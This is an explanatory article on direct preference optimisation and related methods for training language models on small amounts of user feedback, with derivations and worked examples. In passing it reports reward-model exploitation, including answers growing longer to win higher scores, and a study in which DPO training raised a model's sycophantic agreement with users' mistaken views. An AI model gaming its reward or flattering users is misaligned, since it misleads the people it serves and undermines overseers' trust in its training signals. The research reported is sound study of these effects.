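# Learning from small amounts of user feedback: direct preference optimisation and related methods

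## Fine-tuned models, user feedback and how its efficiency is measured

A language model used as an assistant can continue to learn from user feedback after its release. Users give feedback when they choose between two answers, rate one, correct a draft or complain. Training on this feedback changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method for training on choices between pairs of answers. Other methods use ratings, edits or ordinary conversation. Some use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The amount of human feedback each method needs is important because one user or small company can supply only a limited amount.

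### From pretraining to preference training

Developers build an assistant in three stages. During pretraining, the model trains on a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to reproduce example answers, which teaches it to follow instructions in a suitable style. In the last stage, preference training, people compare answers the model has generated, and training makes the favoured kind more probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this stage as a response to the limits of supervised fine-tuning. Good example answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as politeness and creativity have no single correct answer to copy. People can often tell which of two condolence letters is better even if they could not write a good one themselves.

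A fine-tuned assistant reflects the tastes of the people whose comparisons it was trained on, and users differ. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, took 5,000 users from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and had a language model summarise what each seemed to like. About half (49.9%) leaned towards long, informative answers and 36.0% towards short ones, so no single answer length will suit both groups. In tone, 84.5% leaned towards the formal and 4.9% towards the casual and humorous. The exact shares deserve some caution because the users did not state these preferences themselves.

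OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for programmers, recommends the method for summaries that should focus on the right things and for chat messages that need a certain tone. In its example, about the weather in San Francisco, the preferred answer gives a forecast with temperatures, while the other only describes the weather as not particularly cold. Microsoft (2026) also recommends the method for matching a brand's voice and reducing harmful output. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) focuses on small models on phones and laptops, which are given tasks they were not trained for. Retraining these models centrally would mean sending the user's conversations off the device.

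Any such adjustment requires access to the weights, or a company that will train them on request. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July, and the remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

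### Policies, probabilities and adapters

Preference methods treat the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. For the prompt "Can I return this jacket?", a shop's AI assistant might have a 50% chance of giving a curt yes, a 30% chance of giving a friendly yes that lists the conditions, and a 20% chance of giving some other answer.

The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 make an answer with probability 0.1. For answers of realistic length, the product is very small. For example, 200 tokens at 0.5 each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. The log-probability of the three-token answer is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30,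 and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer.

Training needs a fixed point from which to measure change. The reference model is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which training starts. If the reference model gives the friendly answer a probability of 0.3 and the policy now gives it 0.6, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm 0.69. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages this log-ratio over the answers that the policy itself produces:

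KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) · log [policy(y) / reference(y)],

where the sum runs over all answers y to a prompt. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the reference model splits evenly between them. A policy that has moved to 80/20 has a KL divergence of 0.19, one at 99/1 has 0.64, and one that has not moved has zero.

Fine-tuning can train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original model stays frozen. The usual design is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank-8 adapter adds two thin grids, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The developer can keep one base model and swap in a different adapter for each customer, or remove the adapter to restore the original. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers DPO with either an adapter or full fine-tuning. It advises that training all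 the weights may align the model better, but that an adapter is enough for most uses. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* cites research from Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured adapters matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute.

### The forms of feedback and what they cost

A label is one unit of human judgement. Its price to the person who gives it depends heavily on its form.

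- A choice between two answers produces a preference pair, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had contractors compare video clips one to two seconds long, and the average query took them three to five seconds. Text takes longer, since the person has to read both answers.
- A rating, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars, requires reading only one answer. The difficulty is holding to the same standard from one day to the next. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to obtain than consistent scores.
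- An edit costs however long the rewriting takes, though a user who needs the text will often do that work anyway. It yields a preference pair, the new version over the old, and shows exactly which words were wrong.
- A demonstration is a complete answer written from scratch. This is the most expensive form, and it requires someone who can do the task.
- A follow-up message costs the user nothing extra, because it is part of the conversation. The developer pays instead, by having to work out what the message implies about the previous answer.

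Jin and colleagues used a language model to classify the messages in WildChat. They found that 26.5% were renewed attempts that contained a correction, a clarification or some other feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. A system that learned only from positive feedback would therefore have few examples.

### From choices to rewards

A choice says which answer a person liked better, and most training methods need a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It supposes that each answer has a hidden quality score, its reward r, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people choose one over the other:

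P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A reward gap of 0 gives a predicted preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change them.

A few labels can mislead because, at a reward gap of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the worse answer 27% of the time. Five people voting independently on the same pair would reach a correct majority about 88% of the time, but this takes five times as many labels. People also make mistakes when the difference is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of choices are random, which caps the predicted agreement at 95% however large the gap. The model also uses one reward scale for everybody. If half the users want short answers and half want long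 ones, the fitted gap is near zero, as it would be if nobody cared about length.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic way to use these rewards. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, fitted a reward model, a network that scores behaviour, to people's choices between clips of simulated robots and Atari games, while training a policy to earn high predicted scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked model outputs to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then raised the policy's scores. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter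 InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The standard RLHF objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. A higher β (beta) keeps the policy closer to the reference model, its starting point. Without this restraint, the policy will exploit flaws in the reward model. DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, as Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

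### How small is small?

Methods described as efficient use very different amounts of feedback. Some of Kongsilp's models improved on an online-shopping test after learning from no more than seven accepted attempts. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) presents just under 20,000 choices as a large reduction from the 200,000 that the conventional method in its comparison needed.

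| Study | Feedback used | Result | Who gave the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kongsilp | 0–7 accepted attempts in 14 days | average test score of 42, against 14 without training | simulated user |
| Christiano and colleagues, standard robot tasks | 700 choices per task | nearly matched training on the true reward | mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | 900 choices in under an hour | a simulated robot that does backflips | the researchers |
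| Asghari and colleagues | under 20,000 choices | same win rate as an older method with 200,000 | simulator |
| Ouyang and colleagues | example answers for about 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 | 85% win rate over GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters | 40 contractors |

The counts are not directly comparable. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, so 33,000 ranked prompts contain far more than 33,000 comparisons. The smallest figure, Kongsilp's seven or fewer, counts only the attempts kept as training examples. In each run, the model made about 420 first attempts, the simulated user commented on most of them, and the model tried a second time after a rejection.

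Before training, the model bought something on only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. Successful training mostly taught it to finish the purchase, and the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. A handful of examples can therefore be enough to correct one bad habit, but this result doesn't show how many are needed to teach a skill.

### Two measures of feedback efficiency

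Feedback efficiency is how few labels a method needs to reach a stated level of performance. One common measure counts the labels needed to reach a given win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's. A model identical to its opponent wins 50%. Asghari and colleagues plotted win rate against the number of labels for several methods, all starting from the same 9-billion-parameter model. They got their more than tenfold reduction in the number of labels by comparing how many each method needed to reach the same win rate.

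Such a ratio depends on where on the curves it is measured. The same researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves beyond the data. The win rate also depends on the opponent. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3 and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

The other measure is the share of a performance gap that the feedback recovers:

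share recovered = (score with feedback − score without training) / (best attainable score − score without training).

In Kongsilp's first experiment, the untrained model averaged 14.2 points. Models that learned from the true outcome of every attempt averaged 63.2, and models that learned only from the user's clear verdicts averaged 41.6. Training on verdicts therefore achieved 27.4 points of the 49-point gain from true outcomes, or 56%. Of the five runs trained on verdicts, three ended between 54 and 61 and two between 14 and 19, about where they had started, so none was close to the 41.6 average. With so few labels, the result can depend on which ones happen to arrive, and a mean reported without its spread doesn't show this.

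The method in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reached 54% to 57% of the score of an "oracle", an idealised benchmark that picks each simulated student's settings with hindsight. The oracle uses the same features as the method and removes only 81% to 85% of the avoidable losses from random choices, so the method's share of a perfect score would be lower.

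Some researchers instead report the number of labels as a percentage of a full dataset. In *RLTHF* (2025), people labelled the examples where their judgement would help most, and a language model labelled the rest. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with 6% of the usual human annotations. For a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 6% is still 6,000 judgements. The reward model's accuracy also doesn't directly measure the quality of the answers a user would see.

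### Why a simulated judge is not a user

Experiments on efficiency need enormous numbers of judgements, so researchers often simulate them. In the study by Asghari and colleagues, a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made every choice while the policies were being trained. It also calculated the final win rates, so a policy that picked up its quirks would score higher for them. The simulated choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which the learning algorithm also assumes. The researchers argue that the simulator is much larger than the models it trains, so its choices are complex enough to resemble human ones. This is reasonable, but only an experiment with people could settle it.

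Where researchers have compared them, model-derived scores and human choices agree only partly. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), the scores favoured the same answer as human annotators in about 68% of roughly 5,200 comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. In the cases where the two disagreed, training on the scores worked better than training on the human choices, so the human label is not necessarily the more useful one.

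Christiano and colleagues ran the same algorithm with human labels and with simulated ones. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient, except on one task where they did better. On the Atari games, human labels often did only as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. The researchers suspected that mistakes, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of work caused the shortfall. Each result with human labels came from a single run, but the number of simulated labels a task needs still looks more like a best case than a forecast of how many human labels it would need.

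Training can raise a model's scores on automatic metrics without improving its answers, so it helps to have people judge the answers after training. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) did this with a double-blind survey of 107 volunteers from a deep learning class and the technology industry. These volunteers only stand in for users, because they judged answers to prompts from a dataset, whereas a user has their own task and may find out later whether the answer worked.

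### Names that mislead

The names of these methods don't reliably indicate how they train. Jin and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, but both versions of it train with DPO on pairs of answers. One version rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message and pairs the rewrite with the original. The other samples many answers and uses a reward model to pick the best and worst.

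Reinforcement fine-tuning on user feedback, in the strict sense, requires answers sampled from the policy and a reward derived from what users chose, rated or wrote. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a service that samples answers and reinforces the high-scoring ones, but the scores come from a programmable grader that the developer defines, so users need not be involved.

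## How direct preference optimisation learns from a pair of answers

DPO makes the chosen answer in each preference pair more probable relative to the rejected one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it from the RLHF objective. They solved algebraically for the policy that best satisfies that objective and used the result to train on the pairs directly.

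### The best policy under the RLHF objective

Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model. In these symbols, the RLHF objective is

average reward r(x, y) of the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Besides guarding against flaws in the reward model, the KL term discourages the policy from giving one high-scoring answer every time. Reinforcement learning approaches the maximum by trial and error, but if the policy could take any probabilities at all, there is an exact solution:

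π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy, π*, multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the reference model has only three possible replies. One is friendly and has a reward of 1, the other two have a reward of 0, and β is 1.

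| Reply | Old probability | Reward | Factor exp(r/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.40 |
| Friendly | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.54 |
| Evasive | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 1.515, which is Z. The blunt reply is still six times as probable as the evasive one, because their rewards are equal. An unchanged policy gets an average reward of 0.30 and no penalty. One that always gives the friendly reply gets a reward of 1 but a KL penalty of 1.20, for a total of −0.20. The solution in the table gets an average reward of 0.54 and a penalty of 0.12, for a total of 0.42.

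No other policy can exceed that total. Rearranged, the objective for a given prompt is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on the policy π. The KL divergence is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

### From the policy back to the reward

The solution is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ answers of 200 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

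r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The reward is now the log-ratio between the best policy and the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the parcel example, the log-ratio is 0.58 for the friendly reply and −0.42 for the blunt one. They differ by 1, as do the original rewards.

The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing more than this gap to predict a choice. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. With y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, the predicted probability of the user's choice is σ(β · h), where

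h = log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)].

This h is the relative shift: how much further the policy has moved towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one. DPO adjusts the policy so that these predictions fit the labels. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(β · h), averaged over the preference pairs.

Calculating the loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The quantity β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the policy's implicit reward, which is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". Rafailov and colleagues also proved that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, any reward function has a matching policy whose implicit rewards differ from it only by a constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither the predicted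 choices nor the best policy, so writing the reward in this form loses nothing important.

The proof concerns what a policy can represent, but training on a limited set of pairs may still produce a different policy. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, point out that no theorem establishes how much the average reward rises when the DPO loss falls. The loss is computed only on answers in the dataset, while users see answers the policy writes.

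### One pair from start to finish

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so h is 0 for every pair. The predicted preference is therefore 50%, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

Suppose that some updates raise the log-probability of the chosen answer by 1 and lower that of the rejected answer by 1, so the relative shift h is 2. The chosen answer is now 2.7 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about a third as probable. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the predicted preference is σ(0.2), or 55%, and the loss is 0.598. For a predicted preference of 90%, β · h must be about 2.2, so h must be about 22.

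A shift of 22 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 3.5 billion, but small changes to each token can produce it, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If both answers have 200 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, raising the chosen answer's tokens to 52.8% and lowering the rejected answer's to 47.3% is enough. Real training doesn't spread the change so evenly, but a small, consistent change in word choice can still make the loss low.

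The gradient shows how each update produces this tilt. It is the direction in which a change of the weights would increase the loss fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. For one pair,

gradient = −β · σ(r̂(y_r) − r̂(y_c)) · [∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights.

- The bracket sets the direction. A step against the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one.
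- The σ factor sets how much the pair counts. It equals the probability that the policy currently gives to the opposite choice: 0.5 at the start, 0.45 after the shift of 2, and 0.1 once the predicted preference reaches 90%. For a pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round it can approach 1.
- β scales the whole update.

The σ factor keeps training stable. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with an older method, unlikelihood training, which also raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, but without this weight. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, unlikelihood training can keep lowering the rejected answer's log-probability indefinitely. When they used it to summarise Reddit posts, the model produced text that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

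The factor has a drawback when a user clicks the wrong button. The algorithm treats the mislabelled pair as one that the policy ranks badly wrong, so that pair changes the policy more than a correctly labelled pair that the policy already ranks correctly.

The loss also depends only on the relative shift. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 3, h is again 2 and the loss is again 0.598. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training program, DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected answers less probable, rather than by making chosen ones more probable. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, which makes other answers, ones nobody compared, more probable.

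### What β controls

The reference model and β together replace the explicit KL penalty of RLHF. For the parcel example, the table shows how far the best policy moves at different settings, and how large the relative shift must be for DPO to predict a choice with 90% confidence.

| β | New probability of the friendly reply (was 0.30) | Relative shift for a 90% predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
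| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

A low β therefore lets the same labels change the policy much more. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, gives a range from 0 to 2. Values near 2 preserve the model's existing style, while values near 0 change it aggressively and can make its output overly specialised. The guide recommends starting around 1, but its worked example uses 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

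At the start of training, the σ factor is 0.5 for every pair, so a larger β makes the first push stronger. But the push then fades after a much smaller shift, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. It never fades completely, because σ never quite reaches 1. If no label contradicts a pair, the loss keeps falling as long as the gap widens, which can lead to overfitting. A variant called IPO uses a fixed target for the gap instead.

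Values of β from different training recipes can be hard to compare. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, gives a β of 5, but its version of DPO averages the log-ratio over the tokens of an answer instead of adding it up. For two answers of 200 tokens each, this has the same effect as a β of 0.025 on the totals, so the recipe is looser than the usual 0.1, even though a β of 5 looks extremely conservative.

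### Why a few pairs can have an effect

The solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the model's existing probabilities. If the model gives the friendly reply 30% of the time, a modest factor makes it the usual reply. The same factor has little effect on an answer with a probability of one in a million. At β = 1, a reward of 1 raises that probability to just 2.7 in a million, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Preference pairs are therefore most effective when they select among things the model can already do.

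OpenAI's worked example trains GPT-4.1 mini to answer a fictional company's customers in an enthusiastic tone. The model itself wrote both answers in every pair, after being told to be outrageously friendly for the chosen answer and terse and impolite for the rejected one. It could evidently do both before training, and its ordinary replies already averaged 2.5 on an enthusiasm scale from 0 to 4. The 400 training pairs only had to make the friendly manner its default.

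Supervised fine-tuning before DPO helps because it can make the model more likely to produce the desired behaviour. OpenAI's guide recommends fine-tuning on some of the preferred answers first, so that DPO can make smaller changes to the weights and training is more stable. Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model for a dialogue task, so they similarly trained a base model to imitate the chosen answers. They used the result as both the starting point for DPO and the reference model.

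A few hundred pairs can also change the model's replies to prompts that nobody labelled. The derivation doesn't explain this, because it treats every prompt separately. The model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes the reply to one delivery question warmer also tends to make replies about refunds warmer. This is usually welcome for tone. A preference that applies only to delivery questions would need pairs showing that it doesn't apply to other questions.

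DPO does little to teach a model an ability it lacks. Someone may prefer a correct tax calculation to an incorrect one, but if the model can't do the calculation, training on the pair mostly raises the probability of the correct answer's exact text. OpenAI's guide lists completely new tasks among the poor uses of DPO. Even for style, it recommends thousands to tens of thousands of pairs in real applications, so its 400-pair example is a demonstration of the procedure, not a recommended minimum.

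### The training loop

A DPO run needs a starting model and a file of preference pairs. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Set some pairs aside for testing.
2. Run the reference model once over all the answers and store their log-probabilities.
3. Take a small batch of pairs and calculate the policy's log-probabilities for the same answers.
4. Compute the loss and its gradient, and change the weights by a small step.
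5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until training has gone through all the pairs once or a few times. One full pass is an epoch.

Step 2 saves memory because the reference model is frozen and the answers are fixed, so the log-probabilities it assigns to them never change and can be stored. According to Lambert, storing them cuts peak memory use by about half compared with running both models side by side. Using an adapter also saves memory, because the same model with its adapter switched off can serve as the reference.

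The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is unusually low in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used one millionth (10⁻⁶), and Lambert says DPO didn't catch on until late 2023 partly because people took time to discover how low the rate should be. Adapters work with a higher rate, and Hugging Face suggests about 10⁻⁵. Thinking Machines, a company that offers fine-tuning, uses the same rate in its example with a one-billion-parameter model.

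Training settings chosen for large datasets need adjusting when there are few pairs. Rafailov and colleagues used 64 pairs per update and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 150 updates. OpenAI's 400-pair example uses 8 pairs per update and two epochs, which makes 100 updates, so with a 150-update warm-up it would end before reaching the full learning rate. If it used 64 pairs per update, it would have only about seven updates per epoch.

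The loss can also diverge without warning during training, as Lanchantin and colleagues often saw. They used Adam, an algorithm that converts gradients into weight changes, and made divergence rarer by raising a small constant in it called epsilon. If epsilon is too small, Adam makes steps of roughly constant size even when the gradient has almost vanished.

During training, Hugging Face's program reports the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. This can reach 100% while the model's replies stay the same, because even a tiny shift in the chosen answer's favour counts. The program also reports the log-probability of the chosen answers, which shows whether they are becoming more probable or only falling more slowly than the rejected ones. Neither measurement replaces reading the model's replies to new prompts.

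User feedback usually arrives over weeks, so a developer may want to train in several rounds. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines this with adapters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each round starts from the previous round's adapter and uses the policy at that point as the reference model. β then restrains how far the policy moves in each round, but not in total. After ten rounds, the policy may be far from the original model even if each round moved it only a little. The study therefore measures every stage against the original model, and a developer could do the same to detect gradual drift.

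### Online DPO

Plain DPO is an offline method, meaning that its pairs are fixed before training starts, and another model may have written the answers. As the policy changes, its own answers resemble those in the pairs less and less. It may start doing something that no pair addresses, such as ending each reply with an apology.

Online DPO collects new pairs during training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe a simple version:

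1. Pick a prompt and sample two answers from the current policy.
2. Ask a judge which answer is better.
3. Update the policy on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

The sampled answers depend on the policy's weights, which would complicate the gradient. Guo and colleagues treat the answers as fixed text once sampled, so the gradient is the same as in offline DPO.

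The judge was a large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the policy was a very small one. Human raters compared this policy, trained with online DPO, with one trained with offline DPO on existing human preferences. For summaries, they preferred online DPO in 64% of cases and offline DPO in 8%, with the rest ties. For helpful dialogue, they preferred online DPO in 59% of cases and offline DPO in 20%. The offline policy's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while the online policy's kept rising.

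The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh answers, because the online and offline versions also differed in their judge and supply of labels. Online DPO overtook the offline version after about 4,000 updates of 128 pairs each, by which point the AI judge had made about 512,000 choices. Guo and colleagues considered human labels too expensive for this procedure.

For a closer comparison, Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the model that writes the answers receives the latest weights. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts from WildChat. A reward model scored several answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. The table gives win rates, as scored by two AI judges, on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following that corrects for answer length.

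| Training | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| New weights every 10 updates | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| New weights after every update | 83.1% | 62.8% |

The same reward model labelled the pairs in every version, so the large gain over offline DPO is good evidence that fresh answers help. Refreshing the answers every 10 updates, or roughly every 310 prompts in this experiment, worked almost as well as refreshing them after every update. This matters for feedback from people, who can't respond within the seconds between two updates. A company could collect choices on the current model, train on them, and then release the new version to its users. An interval of 100 updates worked well for mathematics but made training too unstable on the chat prompts.

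New answers still have to be labelled. A complete run in this experiment went through the 1,000 prompts about 47 times, with new pairs each time. Only a reward model could judge that many pairs, and the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers grow longer during training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and they corrected for this when choosing which version of the policy to keep.

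How the two answers are drawn also affects how fast the policy learns. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) analyses a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each answer. If both answers are drawn uniformly at random, the error in the implicit reward shrinks by at least a constant factor with each step. If some pairs instead combine an answer that has a high implicit reward under the policy with one that has a low implicit reward, the error shrinks far faster, roughly squaring at each step. This faster rate requires exact gradients. With noisy estimates, the proof guarantees only the slower rate, and only until the error reaches a level that depends on the noise. A practical version still beat plain DPO by 7.4% on a safety dataset.

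### DPO in 2026

Researchers have proposed many changes to the original loss, and Hugging Face's program now offers more than a dozen options. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers three of the best-known alternatives. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference penalty and needs no reference model. SimPO also needs no reference model, and it averages log-probabilities over the length of an answer so that longer answers gain no advantage. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

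Evidence for the refinements is mixed. *GroupDPO* (2026) uses several answers per prompt instead of one pair, and reports that adding a term that directly raises the probability of good answers is critical for performance and stability. Lanchantin and colleagues had tried both ideas on mathematics problems and found no clear benefit from either. They suggest that the extra term didn't clearly help because the probability of the chosen answers had not fallen much in their runs. Lambert thinks the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among these algorithms.

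Developers have changed where the pairs come from more than they have changed the loss. Olmo 3, an open model from late 2025, was trained on around 260,000 pairs. In almost half of them, the chosen answer was simply the one from the stronger of two models (32 billion parameters against 0.6 billion), and nobody compared the two texts. This approach, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the policy learns from a clear difference in quality even if neither answer resembles its own. That seems to conflict with the case for on-policy data, and nobody has yet reconciled the two.

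Training on such pairs can have unintended effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users' mistaken views. The rate more than doubled during the DPO stage, and later reinforcement learning didn't reverse the increase. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more of this agreement than training on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

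Large developers now tend to use DPO as an intermediate stage of training. Olmo 3 went from supervised fine-tuning to DPO and then to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Thomson* (2026), a report on updating large models with new knowledge, uses two rounds of DPO as a cheaper way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The second round trains the model on long research tasks with tools. *Limite 1B* describes a single epoch of DPO on about 18,000 pairs. This follows distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's predictions, and comes before further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

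## What goes wrong when there are only a few pairs

DPO can fit a small set of preference pairs almost perfectly, and its loss can keep falling, while the model's replies get worse. One click on a preferred answer doesn't show how strongly people prefer it, and a few hundred pairs don't cover most prompts or most possible answers.

### Why one vote looks like certainty

Suppose 80% of a shop's customers prefer a friendly reply to a blunt one. If thousands of them voted, the average DPO loss would be lowest when the policy predicts an 80% preference. That happens when β · h is 1.39, where h is the relative shift towards the friendly reply. At β = 0.1, h would be about 14. But a small dataset usually has one vote per pair. If the only voter picks the friendly reply, the observed preference is 100%, which no finite reward gap can produce in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss therefore keeps falling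 as h grows, and is lowest when the policy gives the blunt reply zero probability.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that β cannot prevent this. If β · h must be infinite, h must be too, whether β is 0.1 or 100. In the RLHF objective, an infinite reward outweighs any KL penalty. β therefore restrains the policy least when the labels look most certain, as they always do when each pair has only one vote.

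One experiment by Azar and colleagues has three possible answers, a, b and c, and one vote on each pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. DPO moved all the probability to a at every β they tried. If an answer loses every comparison, its probability goes to zero. Azar and colleagues expect this to be the more common problem in real data, because many answers in a small dataset appear only once.

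The policy in this experiment consisted of three adjustable numbers, trained for 18,000 steps. A language model trained on a few hundred pairs makes far fewer updates and stops well short of the optimum, so early stopping gives some protection. RLHF may have further protection because its separate reward model rarely fits the labels perfectly, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect.

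Collecting more votes on each pair also helps. If the true preference is 80%, three voters will all pick the friendly reply 51% of the time and five voters 33% of the time, so fewer pairs look certain. Making more pairs from the same prompts is a poor substitute. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested DPO on writing sonnets. With 65 or 97 pairs, DPO raised a score of about 42 by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. With 325 pairs built from 65 prompts, training became unstable and the score didn't improve.

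### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the relative shift a target:

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))², averaged over the preference pairs.

The setting τ (tau) plays the role of β. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 148. If training overshoots the target, the gradient changes sign and moves the policy back towards it. At the same shift, DPO with β = 0.1 predicts only a 62% preference, so its gradient would keep increasing the shift.

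IPO's objective is the probability that the policy's answer beats a comparison answer, minus τ times the KL divergence. A probability can't exceed 1, so it can't outweigh the penalty the way an infinite reward does. Each pair is counted in both directions, with a desired shift of 1/τ in one and 0 in the other, so the target that minimises the squared errors is the midpoint, 1/(2τ). The target shrinks if voters disagree about a pair. With an 80/20 split and τ = 0.1, it is 3 instead of 5.

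The table shows the final probability of the better of two answers when everyone prefers it and the reference model gives each 50%.

| β or τ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 73% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
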